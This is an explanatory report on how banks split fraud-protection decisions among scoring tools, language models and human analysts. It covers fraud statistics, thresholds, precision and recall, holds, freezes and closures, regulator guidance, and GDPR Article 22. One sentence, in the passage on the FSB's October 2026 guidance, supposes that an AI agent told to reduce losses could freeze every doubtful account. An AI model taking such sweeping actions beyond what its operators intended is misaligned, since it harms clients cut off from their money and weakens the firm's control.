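# Dividing decisions between AI tools and human advisers in financial fraud protection

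## Financial fraud, the tools that flag it, and the decisions that follow

Financial fraud protection is the work that banks, brokers, payment companies and financial advisers do to stop criminals from taking their clients' money. Software does most of the monitoring. It checks card purchases, transfers and logins as they happen, scans messages and documents, and flags whatever resembles earlier fraud. Someone then has to decide, case by case or in advance through the tool's settings, whether to let the payment through, delay it, warn the client or lock the account. A client may lose her savings if a fraud is missed, or lose the house she is buying if a genuine payment is blocked.

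US consumers reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, according to *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The true total is larger because most victims never complain to an authority, but nobody knows by how much. For 2024, reported losses were a little over $12 billion, and the FTC estimated that actual losses could be as high as $195.9 billion.

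### The kinds of fraud

In unauthorised fraud, someone other than the account holder makes a payment without consent, such as a criminal who buys a phone online with a stolen card number. In an authorised scam, which British sources call authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal deceives the account holder into making the payment. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body of British banks, gives the example of a home buyer who means to send a deposit to his solicitor but sends it to the new account given in a criminal's message.

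Phishing and fraudulent contracts are methods that can lead to either unauthorised fraud or an authorised scam. In a phishing message, a criminal poses as a trusted sender to extract information or prompt an action. If he texts a victim as her bank, asks for a one-time passcode and uses it to load her card into a digital wallet on his own phone, that is unauthorised fraud. If she instead follows his instruction to move her savings to a "safe" account, the loss counts as an authorised scam. A fraudulent contract is an agreement that one side never intends to honour, or that describes something that does not exist, such as a subscription form for shares in a fictitious wine fund. The client signs and pays by choice, so the loss is usually classed as an authorised scam.

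Phishing has become harder to spot by eye, and clumsy wording is a weaker clue than it used to be. The European Payments Council, an association of payment providers, warns that criminals use generative AI to personalise their messages and get past language barriers, according to The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report* (2026).

The clearest figures on the split between the two main types of fraud are British, though they come from the industry rather than a government office. Criminals stole £659.5 million in the first half of 2026, of which £343.5 million was unauthorised fraud and £316 million authorised scams, according to the UK Finance data in LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026). The split is close to even by value, but there were 1.64 million unauthorised cases and only 138,345 authorised ones, with average losses of roughly £210 and £2,300 respectively. A bank that judged its defences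 by the number of cases would mostly be judging its card defences. On bank transfers alone, deception already accounts for most fraud. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) puts its share at 67.2%, up from 45.6% a year earlier.

### One transfer, from login to appeal

A client uses her bank's app to send £9,000 to an account she has never paid before. The bank does not know whether her builder has asked for a deposit or a caller has told her that her savings are in danger.

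Fraud-detection tools usually use identity details, the device, login patterns, the client's behaviour in the app, her history with the payee and the amount, according to The Paypers, a trade publication on payments. Some of the best evidence comes before the payment. Albena Petkova of the Bulgarian payments company BORICA, quoted in Investor.bg's *Платежните измами в Европа надхвърлят 4,2 млрд. евро през последната година*, describes fraud as a series of apparently legitimate steps, such as a password change, a new device and a raised payment limit, and believes that a bank that waits for the transfer is already late.

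Fixed rules usually screen a payment early on. These are instructions written by a person, such as to flag any transfer above a certain sum to a new payee abroad, or to stop any payment to an account on a blocklist. Rules are quick and easy to explain. FinScan, which sells this kind of screening software, claims that most of its checks finish in under a quarter of a second, according to The Paypers' *FinScan strengthens AML screening and real-time payments coverage*. But a criminal who learns a rule's limit can stay just beneath it.

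A machine-learning model then weighs the signals together. Engineers train it on past payments, each marked as fraudulent or genuine, so that it picks up combinations of signals that nobody wrote a rule for. It produces a score for how likely fraud is. A score of 84 out of 100 means an 84% chance of fraud only if the bank has checked its scores against later outcomes and adjusted them to match.

The bank acts on a score only when it reaches a set threshold. Suppose the bank shows a warning from 60, calls in a person from 80 and blocks the payment from 95. These thresholds are fixed rules applied to the output of a learned model, and people at the bank choose them, partly according to how many reviewers they can afford. The £9,000 transfer scores 84, so it becomes an alert for a person to review.

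Passing a case to a person in this way is called deferral. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, describe how it works at online merchants. The model handles most of the thousands of daily purchases, and fraud analysts review only the small fraction, 5% in the paper's example, where the model's prediction is least certain. The analyst considers the model's score alongside other evidence, including the client's history, and may call the client.

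Firms use language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, mainly for work with text. A model can summarise the case for the analyst, read an email or contract the client has forwarded, review a call transcript, or draft the notice. It can also recommend what to do, and the firm can configure whether the recommendation takes effect without human involvement.

The analyst now makes the final decision, which takes effect on the client unless someone later reverses it. If no analyst is on duty, the threshold determines the decision. The bank notifies the client in the app, by text or by telephone, often vaguely, because a full explanation would also teach fraudsters what to avoid. If she objects, she can prove who she is, explain the payment and ask the bank to look again. She can then make a formal complaint and, in many countries, go to an ombudsman or a court. A good bank records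 how the case ended and uses the result when it next refits the model.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false positive is a genuine payment, message or client that the tool flags as fraudulent. A false negative is a fraud that the tool or the reviewer lets pass. Recall and precision describe how often these errors happen. Recall is the share of all frauds that the tool flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are frauds.

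The Central Bank of Ireland puts fraud at about 1 in 10,000 payment transactions, so a bank that handles a million payments can expect around 100 frauds among them. Suppose its tool flags 1,000 payments, and 80 of those are fraudulent:

- recall = 80 frauds flagged ÷ 100 frauds in all = 80%
- precision = 80 frauds flagged ÷ 1,000 payments flagged = 8%

The bank has missed 20 frauds and troubled 920 honest clients. Only 8% of the tool's alerts are correct because fraud is so rare, and even a very good tool can be wrong in most of its alerts. Accuracy, the share of all payments that the tool classifies correctly, is close to useless here because a tool that never flagged anything would score 99.99%. A higher threshold generally raises precision and lowers recall.

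Anyone reading a supplier's figures for these ratios should ask how the supplier knows which payments were fraudulent. Leitão and colleagues point out that a purchase can only prove fraudulent if the merchant lets it through. If the tool declines it, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent, so a false positive may be recorded as a success. Missed frauds can also go unrecorded. UK Finance notes that victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to realise what has happened, and research by the Irish central bank found that 38% of fraud victims never tell their provider or any authority. Every unreported fraud counts as a genuine payment in the data, which makes recall look better than it is.

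The industry's best-known statistic, that British banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, needs the same careful reading. It is a kind of recall, measured in money rather than cases, and it covers only unauthorised fraud, the kind that tools are best placed to catch.

### Why a deceived client is hard to detect

If a thief had stolen the client's password, the £9,000 transfer would probably have left traces, such as an unfamiliar phone, a login from another city or a different typing rhythm. If the man on the telephone has persuaded her to make the transfer herself, those signs are missing. She uses her own phone, passes the fingerprint check and truthfully confirms in the app that she wants to make the payment. The bank has no record of her false belief about where the money is going.

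European data show that this weakens older defences. Since 2020, EU law has required strong customer authentication, meaning at least two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a registered phone. The European Banking Authority, or EBA (2025), and the European Central Bank found that payments with this check were generally less prone to fraud, especially card payments, but that the effect on bank transfers was less clear. In Latvia, 89% of fraudulent electronic payments in 2025 had passed secure authentication, according to the country's central bank, Latvijas Banka (2026). The bank takes this as a sign that criminals now target payers rather than the technology. The figure does not distinguish between clients who sent the money themselves and clients who approved a payment that a thief had set up, but in both cases the identity check did not stop the fraud.

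Some authorised scams are easier to stop than others. UK Finance distinguishes scams that redirect a payment meant for a real solicitor or supplier from those in which the client pays the person she intended to pay, who is a fraudster. Comparing the name she typed with the name on the receiving account can expose a redirected payment, but it does not help against a fake investment firm, whose name matches. Redirection scams fell from over half of British authorised losses in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025, while losses to fraudulent payees rose 35% in the last year alone, to £437 million. This pattern fits the idea that name checks and warnings work against redirected payments but not when the client trusts the fraudster. It is not proof, because criminals may have moved to more lucrative scams, and many of the scams that banks logged in 2025 began earlier.

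Long scams also make the comparison the model depends on less reliable. Investment scams often start with a small payment that looks ordinary. British victims made 57,213 payments across 14,893 investment scam cases in 2025, an average of almost four per case, and romance scams averaged 9.7. By the fourth transfer, the payee is no longer new and the client has a history of paying them, so two of the usual warning signs are gone.

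Even when the client is using her own device, the tool can flag a suspicious combination, such as a payee added minutes ago, a large sum and a phone call in progress. This can establish that she may be under someone's influence, and The Paypers argues that the best next source of evidence is then a conversation with her. Hannah Ibberson of the American Bankers Association lists what staff can notice when they talk to a client: whispering, signs of coaching, a refusal to answer simple questions, or a third party who stays on the line. Her guidance in *From controls to care* (Ibberson, 2026) is a practitioner's advice and gives no measured success rate, but payment records seldom contain these cues.

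### What can follow a flag

Firms use different words for these steps and often combine them. In rough order of how hard they fall on the client, with the two that come afterwards or out of her sight at the end:

- Release. The payment goes out, and she may never learn that anything flagged it.
- Warn. She sees a message about the risk and chooses whether to continue.
- Ask for more proof of identity, such as a face scan or a call to a registered number. This can stop a thief. A deceived client passes it.
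- Hold. The firm delays one payment or withdrawal for a limited time. Ibberson suggests 24 to 72 hours for first-time wires, new payees and cryptocurrency purchases, depending on value and risk.
- Refuse. The firm declines this payment and leaves the account working.
- Freeze. The firm blocks all or most use of the account, including the rent and the groceries.
- Close the account. The client has to find another provider, which may be difficult if the reason follows her.
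- Report to the authorities. A financial firm that suspects a crime may have to file a suspicious activity report, which is confidential. She will normally not hear of it.
- Refund. The money has gone, and the firm returns some or all of it under rules that vary with the country and the type of fraud.

A single case can involve several of these decisions. An analyst may hold the £9,000, ring the client, release the payment an hour later and still file a report about the receiving account.

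### Who has the last word

The tool makes the decision whenever its output takes effect before anyone has reviewed it. "The tool decided" is shorthand, though, because people at the firm bought or built the software, set the thresholds and chose what happens above each one, and they can change all of it. When a card payment fails at three in the morning, it fails because somebody decided months earlier how to handle payments of that sort.

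Staff make the final decision when a case reaches them in time and they have the power to act on it, sometimes with no tool involved. In April 2025, two customers came into a British bank branch to pay a roofing company £15,000, on top of £16,000 they had already paid for guttering. UK Finance recounts that the roofers had cold-called them, had given them no contract, and were waiting outside in a van. A staff member alerted the police, who arrested the two people in the van on suspicion of fraud. Earlier payments had gone through on a chip-and-PIN machine, which accepted them because the card was genuine and the PIN was correct. At a brokerage or advisory firm, an adviser who has perhaps known the client for twenty years may play the same role.

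When the firm warns a client but still lets her make the payment, the final decision is hers. It is her money, and she knows things the bank does not, for instance that the builder is real and has already put up the scaffolding. But she is also the person the fraudster has been manipulating. Quartz (2026) describes scams in which criminals convince people that they must transfer their funds to keep them safe, and quotes Patty Hsue of the FTC: "consumers really think they are moving their money to protect it". Warning such a client that her money is in danger may only make her transfer it sooner.

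All three may play a part in the decision on the £9,000 transfer. The tool passes the case on, an analyst telephones the client, and she explains about the builder. If the analyst believes her explanation, the bank releases the money. If he does not believe her and she still wants to send the money, the bank needs to have decided before the call whose decision stands.

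## Which decisions to give the tool and which to keep with people

A bank that wants to settle in advance whose decision stands can choose among four arrangements. They differ in how far the tool may go before a person has looked at the case:

- Advice only. The tool shows a score or a remark, for instance that this is the client's third large withdrawal in a month. An analyst or adviser may act on it or ignore it.
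- Approval first. The tool proposes a particular step, such as refusing a payment, and the step takes effect only once a person approves it.
- Action, then review. The tool takes the step at once, and a person reviews it within a set time, whether or not the client complains.
- Action, with appeal. The tool takes the step, and a person looks at the case only if the client objects.

You can tell which arrangement a firm really uses by what happens to the client when nobody on the staff does anything. Under "advice only" and "approval first", a flag from the tool has no effect on her. Her payment stays blocked until someone reaches her case under "action, then review", or until she complains under "action, with appeal".

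Requiring human approval before the tool acts is hard with payments, because the money can go out before an analyst has reviewed the case. If the tool holds the payment until then, it has already delayed it without anyone's approval. A bank that promises human approval of every refusal may well be using two arrangements, an automatic hold followed by a human decision to refuse or release the payment.

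The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that sets standards for financial regulation, used similar categories in draft guidance on AI in June 2026. In the draft, "human-in-the-loop" means that people approve every decision an AI system makes, which the FSB suggests for situations where accuracy matters more than speed. "Human-on-the-loop" means that people intervene periodically or only where necessary. This is looser than action, then review, because someone who intervenes periodically may never see a particular client's case. Another category, "human-in-command", covers the people who decide how much autonomy a system gets, and all four arrangements need such people.

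### The case for a human final decision

An adviser who knows that a client sold her flat last month will not be surprised when £200,000 leaves her account. In the payment records alone, the same withdrawal looks like the loss of her savings. A firm learns such facts only through conversation, if at all, and most reviewers do not know them. An analyst in a fraud centre has never met the client and reads roughly the same records as the model, so his view may be little more than a second opinion on the same evidence. Knowledge of the client is therefore a good reason to involve advisers and branch staff in large or unusual payments, but not to have a stranger review a declined £30 card purchase.

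An analyst who does not know the client can still ask her questions. Ibberson wants banks to ask not only whether a transaction is risky but also whether the customer is "in a psychologically vulnerable situation". She argues that generic warnings rarely change behaviour and that a discussion with the client is far more effective. However, fraudsters expect the call and can tell the victim what to answer. A chatbot can also ask questions, at any hour and without a queue, but a good analyst adds follow-up questions. If the client says she is paying a builder, the analyst can ask when he started, who recommended him and whether there is a number to ring. A coached client may not have prepared answers to these. Follow-up questions matter most in authorised scams, provided that the bank can delay the payment long enough to talk. With a stolen card, a text message asking the client whether she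 made the purchase is usually enough, and no analyst need be involved.

Accountability would be a reason to keep people involved even if tools were equally accurate. When a bank wrongly locks a man out of his account, somebody should have to explain why. Bhavi Mehta of the consultancy Bain, quoted in The Business Times' *Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, warns that a firm without control over its AI outputs can face significant regulatory liability. Mehta wants a setup in which "a human can intervene".

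Someone can be accountable for a tool's decisions without signing off each case. Under the FSB's draft, firms and individuals remain accountable even where machines do most of the monitoring. The manager who set the threshold also has more influence on the results than an analyst who clears 200 alerts in an eight-hour shift, at a little over two minutes each. Blaming the analyst for what he missed would not protect the next client. For automatic card declines, it is enough that someone is accountable for the rules. Individual sign-off makes sense where the firm needs reasons specific to one client, such as when it closes an account, rejects a refund claim or files a suspicious activity report.

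The client also has a claim to be heard before a firm does her serious harm, and in some cases the law supports it. Advocates of automation accept part of this. Ian Moloney of the American Fintech Council, a US industry association, told Ifrim (2026) that consumers should be able to reach a human representative quickly in disputes and in matters that could materially affect their finances. Hearing the client first can defeat the purpose, because a thief who controls the account would see the message and hurry. For a short hold, a conversation an hour later helps her almost as much as one beforehand, but after a closure her rent payment may bounce before anyone hears her. She should therefore be heard before a closure, a long freeze or a refused refund, but can be heard afterwards when the bank holds a single payment.

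The last argument concerns new kinds of fraud. A model trained on past cases may give a low score to a new scam, while a person can recognise an absurd story without having met it before. But analysts who review alerts see only what the tool flagged, so they will not see a new scam that scores 12 out of 100. It helps to let people start a case themselves, for example when a branch clerk notices a van outside, an adviser has doubts about a contract, or an analyst checks a random sample of low-scoring payments. New scams are therefore a reason to let staff impose holds that the tool did not suggest, but they have much less bearing on who should decide the cases it did flag.

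### The case against

Bank staff could not check every payment. At one minute each, a million payments would take almost 16,700 hours, or about 2,080 eight-hour shifts. The 1,000 alerts from the earlier example, at ten minutes each, would take 167 hours, or 21 shifts, which a bank of that size can staff. People therefore cannot approve every ordinary payment, but they can decide on alerts as long as the bank does not flag more than they can read.

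The balance may shift as banks adopt AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with limited supervision. According to the FSB's draft, monitoring these agents may sometimes have to be continuous or done by AI. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interpreted the draft as a sign that human oversight is reaching its limits.

For instant transfers, speed is a stronger objection to human review than volume, because the money reaches the other bank within seconds and no analyst can read a file that fast. But an automatic hold gives a person hours to decide whether to refuse the payment, so the lack of time justifies the hold and very little else. Card purchases in a shop are an exception. The customer is waiting at the till, so the tool must accept or decline the payment alone.

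People are also inconsistent. Two analysts can read the same file and reach different decisions, and one analyst may be stricter on Monday morning than on Friday evening. A conventional scoring model gives identical inputs the same score every time, which is fairer to clients, who cannot choose their analyst. But it also repeats its mistakes. If it wrongly treats transfers to one country as suspect, every client who sends money to family there is affected. Language models are not reliably consistent either, as the FSB's draft notes that small changes in the wording of a prompt can significantly change the output. Human inconsistency matters most in simple, frequent cases that a written rule could settle, such as whether to ask for a second proof of identity. In harder cases, a bank can have two analysts review the same sample of files and look into their disagreements.

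Banks also hope to save on wages. HSBC is considering cuts of around 20,000 jobs on the assumption that AI will help it shrink its middle and back offices, according to The Business Times. The savings are uncertain. In the same article, J.P. Gownder of the research firm Forrester has not seen the rise in productivity that would justify replacing people on a large scale. A bank that counts only its own costs also misses much of the harm from a wrongful closure, which falls on the client. Cost is a good reason to automate warnings and identity checks, which are numerous and individually minor, but not closures, because an hour of an analyst's time costs little compared with what the client could lose.

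Fatigue can make a human decision worthless. Since most alerts are false, an analyst soon gets used to pressing "release". Reviewers can also develop the opposite habit of approving whatever the tool recommends. The FSB's draft calls this rubber-stamping and advises firms to investigate reviewers who consistently approve an AI agent's recommendations without changing them. Better screens, training and shorter queues may help, and experiments on reviewers give some idea of how much. Fatigue is also a reason to send people fewer alerts, though it hardly applies to decisions that come up only a few times a day.

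A person may also overrule a warning that was right. Suppose that analysts review the same 1,000 alerts, correctly release 95% of the genuine payments but mistakenly release a quarter of the frauds:

- with no review, the tool blocks 80 frauds and 920 genuine payments
- with review, the bank blocks 60 frauds and 46 genuine payments

Review has spared 874 honest clients a block and let 20 frauds through. That is worthwhile if the blocks would have lasted for days and the frauds are small, but not if the blocks would have lasted ten minutes and the frauds would take people's savings.

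Ibberson attributes part of the problem to performance targets. Staff judged on call length are more likely to let a payment through even when something feels wrong. A bank can change the targets. It can also let any analyst override the tool to add a hold, but require a second person to approve the release of a large transfer with a very high score, though not of a £40 purchase.

### Where regulators, industry and consumer groups stand

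In May 2026, two officials of the European Banking Authority (EBA) described its position in interviews published by The Business Times. Alain Otaegui, a policy expert in digital finance, said banks may use AI "with a pretty high degree of automation" for purposes including fraud detection, but must keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". Ruta Merkeviciute, the EBA's head of digital finance, wants people to check results at many points in a chain of AI processes, not only at the end. She cited false positives in fraud detection as one concern.

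If the EBA officials meant "on the loop" in the FSB's sense, they accept that a tool may stop a payment before anyone has looked at it. They did not specify how soon a person must review the case, or whether every case needs review. A bank that reviews each hold within two hours and a bank that samples one hold in 500 could both claim to meet the officials' minimum. The officials were speaking to a journalist, but the EBA's later statements are no more precise. In its autumn 2026 risk report, the EBA says the benefits of AI depend on effective implementation, sound governance and human oversight, according to Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026).

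The FSB's final guidance of October 2026 is stricter about AI agents than its draft was. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and tells firms to set risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The draft had already suggested one such trigger, a transaction above a certain value. The FSB also withdrew its advice to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. In fraud work, an agent told to reduce losses could freeze every doubtful account. But PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) also quotes the guidance's warning that firms which do not adopt AI may be less able to detect and manage cyber threats.

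Industry statements favour automatic action most clearly for delaying payments. When US regulators asked for comments on payments fraud, First Service Credit Union urged the Federal Reserve to add a delay for flagged transactions to its payment networks, so that staff could review them before final settlement, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators' Call Spurs Wide-Ranging Comments on Payments Fraud*. The system would stop the payment and a person would decide what happens to it. Moloney considers AI "inherently better than humans" at taking in large amounts of data and recognising patterns, but he too wants firms to use it to "augment, not replace" their existing processes.

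Other industry groups are more concerned with how regulators classify these tools. The Association of German Public Banks (VÖB, 2025) describes fraud detection as an operational task, in contrast to decision-making with direct legal effect. That description fits a tool that gives an analyst a score much better than one whose score automatically locks an account. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) asked the FSB to keep its guidance proportionate and based on principles, and opposed turning its examples of good practice into prescriptive requirements. That would leave each bank to decide how to divide decisions between the tool and staff, which suits banks that do so carefully.

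The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a US advocacy group, worries about wrongful blocks as well as missed frauds. In comments to regulators, NCLC (2025) asked for guidance on how, and how quickly, consumers can regain access to improperly frozen funds, and on what banks can and should tell them about freezes and closures. It also wants payment systems to take responsibility for the fraud that passes through them. These demands conflict, because a bank that must pay for missed frauds has a reason to hold more payments, unless banks end wrongful holds quickly. In written testimony, NCLC (2025) also links freezes, closures and holds to "debanking", the loss of access to ordinary banking.

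European consumer groups have focused on automated decisions in general. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's proposed changes to data protection law would replace a right not to be subject to such decisions with a provision on when firms may make them. BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, argues in *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus* (2026) that firms should be allowed to use automated decisions only when necessary. Insurance Europe, which represents insurers, supports the clarification and points out that clients would keep their rights to human intervention and to contest a decision. Necessity is a useful standard for fraud work. An automatic hold on an instant transfer can meet it because no person could act in time, but it is hard to see how an automatic account closure could.

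### Four questions for sorting the decisions

The arguments on both sides depend on facts about the particular decision, so a firm can sort its decisions by asking about those facts.

1. How long is there to act? The clock runs from the flag until the money is out of reach. If that is a matter of seconds, a person cannot take the first step.
2. Can the act be undone? Ibberson writes that "False positives are recoverable. False negatives often are not." This is true of a hold that ends after an hour. It is false of a house purchase that collapses because the deposit came late. Undoing an act means putting the client back where she was, which may take more than changing a setting on her account.
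3. Does the missing information lie with a person? It may lie with the client, her adviser, the payee or the bank on the other side. If so, another look at the same records will not supply it, and someone has to ask.
4. How badly does an error hurt the client? Both errors count, the missed fraud and the wrongful block, and so do her circumstances. A frozen account is a nuisance to a client with three others and an emergency to a client with none.

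When there is no time for a person to decide, the tool should act, but only with the mildest step that stops the loss, and a person should review that step before it causes serious harm. When there is time, a person should first approve any action that is hard to undo or that would do serious harm if it were wrong. The tool can take minor, easily reversed steps alone, as long as the client can appeal. Where a decision rests on a reasoned judgement about the client, the tool should only advise and a person should decide, because a score cannot supply that judgement.

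The answers sometimes conflict, as when a thief may be emptying an account whose owner needs the money for tomorrow's rent. Splitting the decision resolves the conflict, with the tool imposing a short stop immediately and a person deciding on anything longer.

| Decision | Time to act | Can it be undone? | Who has the missing information? | Harm from an error | Suggested arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
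| Release | Seconds | Rarely, once the money has moved on | Usually nobody; for flagged payments, the client | None for most payments, severe for a few | Tool alone below the threshold; approval first for a payment already on hold |
| Warn | Seconds | Yes | The client | Small, but frequent warnings lose their effect | Action, with appeal; the client decides whether to pay |
| Ask for more proof of identity | Seconds to minutes | Yes | The client | Small, larger for someone without a smartphone | Action, with appeal to staff who can check identity another way |
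| Hold | Seconds to start, hours to end | Yes, unless a deadline passes | The client | Grows by the hour | Action, then review |
| Refuse | Hours, if a hold is in place | Partly; she can try again | The client or the payee | Moderate, severe if a deadline passes | Approval first; action, with appeal for card purchases |
| Freeze | Seconds during a theft, otherwise hours or days | Partly; missed bills remain | The client | Severe within days | Action, then review within hours during a theft; otherwise approval first |
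| Close the account | Usually days or weeks | Hardly | The client, and staff who know her | Severe and lasting | Advice only; a person decides after hearing her |
| Report to the authorities | Usually days | No | Staff who have studied the case | Hidden from her, so she cannot correct it | Advice only; a person decides and writes the report |
| Refund | Days or weeks | A refusal can be reversed; a payout is hard to recover | The client and the staff who handled the case | Severe if wrongly refused | Tool may pay small, clear claims; approval first for any refusal |

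Of the decisions in the table, release is the hardest to reverse when a payment is fraudulent, even though it may not look like a decision. The tool releases almost all payments on its own, which is tolerable because almost all are genuine and nobody could review them all. Once the tool has flagged a payment and the bank has stopped it, a person should decide whether to release it. Few payments reach that point, and stopping them leaves time for review.

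This division is a starting point that institutions can adjust. A bank whose records show that its analysts mistakenly release many fraudulent payments might let the tool refuse more of them, and a small advisory firm with 200 clients might have a person approve nearly everything. The score at which each step begins is a separate choice that depends on the costs of missing fraud and of stopping legitimate payments.

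### A two-hour hold on a transfer

In the earlier example, a £9,000 transfer to a new payee scored 84. The money will be gone within seconds, so a person cannot decide in time, but a two-hour hold is easy to undo. The bank still needs to find out from the client whether the payee is really her builder. If the tool holds a genuine payment, the builder gets his deposit two hours late, whereas the client loses £9,000 if the bank lets a fraud through.

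The tool should therefore impose the hold itself, and an analyst should ring her before it ends. If the bank held 100 such transfers and 8% were frauds, as in the earlier example, 92 clients making legitimate transfers would wait up to two hours. The eight fraud victims would hear from an analyst before a total of £72,000 left their accounts, though some would insist on paying anyway.

The bank must also decide what happens if the two hours pass and nobody has rung. If the tool can renew its own hold, the customer may lose the use of her money for days without anyone looking at her case. Only a person should be able to extend the hold, and if no one does, the payment should go out. This will let some frauds through on busy evenings, which is a reason to have more analysts on duty then.

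A two-hour hold can harm some customers. If the £9,000 completes a house deposit due at noon, the customer could lose the house. The app can ask about deadlines when it announces the hold, and the bank can move urgent cases to the front of the queue. Because a fraudster will tell his victim to claim a deadline, the bank should call her sooner if she reports one, but never release the payment automatically.

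### Closing a salary account

A warehouse worker has one bank account, which receives his wages every month and pays his rent and phone bill. In a single week, five people who have never paid him before send him £400 each, and he starts to pass the money on. His account also scores 84. The pattern fits a money mule, someone who moves stolen money through his account for criminals, sometimes without knowing it. It fits equally well if he has booked a holiday house for six and is collecting his friends' shares.

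Only the onward transfers are urgent. The tool can hold what remains of the £2,000 and leave his wages alone, and an analyst can review the hold the same day. The closure can wait, and the answers to the other three questions all count against automating it. If the bank closes the account, his next wages have nowhere to go, his rent payment fails, and another bank may turn him away if it learns why. Reopening the account a month later would not undo all of this. He and the five payers can explain the payments, and the payers' banks may know whether any of them has reported a fraud.

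The bank also cannot assume that an appeal would quickly restore his access to the account. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that banks often freeze accounts for weeks after wrongly flagging fraud (Grant, 2024, *Accounts Often Frozen for Weeks on Fraud False Positives, Says CFPB*). A client who lives from one payday to the next cannot wait that long for his wages.

The tool should therefore only advise on the closure. It can assemble the payments, show which ones raised the score and list the payers' banks. An analyst then asks the man about the money, as far as confidentiality rules allow, and someone with the authority to refuse decides whether to close the account. If they decide to close it, the bank gives him time to move his wages elsewhere, where the law permits.

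A careful procedure also gives a real mule more time, which he could use to move money from more victims. The bank can limit that risk by holding the suspicious money and blocking further payments from strangers while it decides. It would then close a knowing mule's account a week later than a tool would have, but it would not cut a customer off from his wages because friends had sent him £2,000 for a holiday house.

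## What the law requires when a machine decides

A bank in the EU would probably break data protection law if it let its software close the warehouse worker's account before any staff member had looked at the case. The relevant rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers automated decisions on any subject, including fraud, lending and recruitment. Britain relaxed its version in 2026, and the United States has no general federal equivalent.

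### Article 22, step by step

Under Article 22, people have a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The leading case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. The article applies when three things are true together:

- There is a decision about a person. The GDPR does not define the word, and the court reads it broadly enough to include a calculated score.
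- The decision rests solely on automated processing. A click from an analyst who confirms whatever the tool proposes does not change that, in the view of data protection regulators.
- The decision has a legal effect on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

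A decision of this kind is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the client, EU or national law authorises it, or the client has given her explicit consent. This applies even if she has not objected, because the CJEU treats the article as a prohibition.

Consent is a poor basis for fraud control because a client can withdraw it, and a thief who controls her account could withdraw it in her name. Legal authorisation is more promising, and the GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something a law may authorise. The preamble does not grant that authority, so a bank that relies on this exception has to point to a law that permits the automated decision and protects the client's rights. The EU's Payment Services Regulation may supply that authority for some holds.

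Even where an exception applies, the client can ask for a person to intervene, and she can give her side and contest the decision. She can also ask the firm for "meaningful information about the logic involved". But a 2026 Dutch survey found that nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention.

Article 22 is stricter about sensitive data, such as health, religion or trade union membership. A bank may hold more of this data than it realises, because a client's regular payments to a clinic, a mosque or a union can reveal it. A fraud model that learns from payees' names could bring sensitive data into an automated freeze. The freeze would then need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

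### A declined card, a week-long freeze and a closure

When a tool declines a €30 card purchase in a shop, it makes an automated decision, but usually not a significant one, because the customer can pay with another card or in cash. Article 22 of the GDPR then does not apply, although the rest of the regulation does. Article 22 could apply if a traveller's only card is declined at a petrol station at midnight. It would almost certainly apply if the tool declined everything she tried to buy for several days, because that amounts to a freeze.

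A week-long freeze that no person has approved is much harder to defend. The client cannot pay her rent or buy food, so the effect is significant. The bank's best argument is that it had to stop a theft to perform its contract with her, which includes keeping her money safe. That argument is persuasive for the first hour, but by the third day an analyst could have looked at the case, so it is difficult to argue that leaving the decision to a machine was still necessary.

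The GDPR sets no limit in hours on an automated freeze. The safest reading is that the tool may impose a short freeze, but a person must decide on any freeze long enough to disrupt the client's life. A promise to review the freeze next week would not help the bank, because the decision remains automated until somebody with the power to lift the freeze has considered it.

Closing the account ends a contract, which is a legal effect, so nobody has to show how badly it harms the customer. The bank would also struggle to justify an automatic closure as necessary when holding the suspicious transfers would be enough. Unless a law authorises the closure, a person has to make the decision.

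The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which takes effect in July 2027, is more specific. It allows firms to use automated processes, including AI, but requires meaningful human intervention in any decision on whether to take on or keep a customer. The customer may ask for an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicious activity report.

### When a score counts as the decision

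The German company SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

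On 7 December 2023 the CJEU ruled that SCHUFA's calculation of a credit score could itself be a decision under Article 22. The referring German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The lenders therefore drew "strongly" on the score, and it played a determining role. The judges were also concerned that clients would be less protected if only the bank's response counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

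The ruling concerned credit, so applying it to fraud scores is an inference, though a fairly natural one. Suppose a bank buys scores from a vendor and freezes every account that scores 95 or more. The vendor's score determines what happens to the client, so the vendor may be making an automated decision about someone it has never dealt with. If so, it would need its own exception. It might rely on the client's contract with the bank, since Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller", but it would have to show that the automated score was necessary for that contract.

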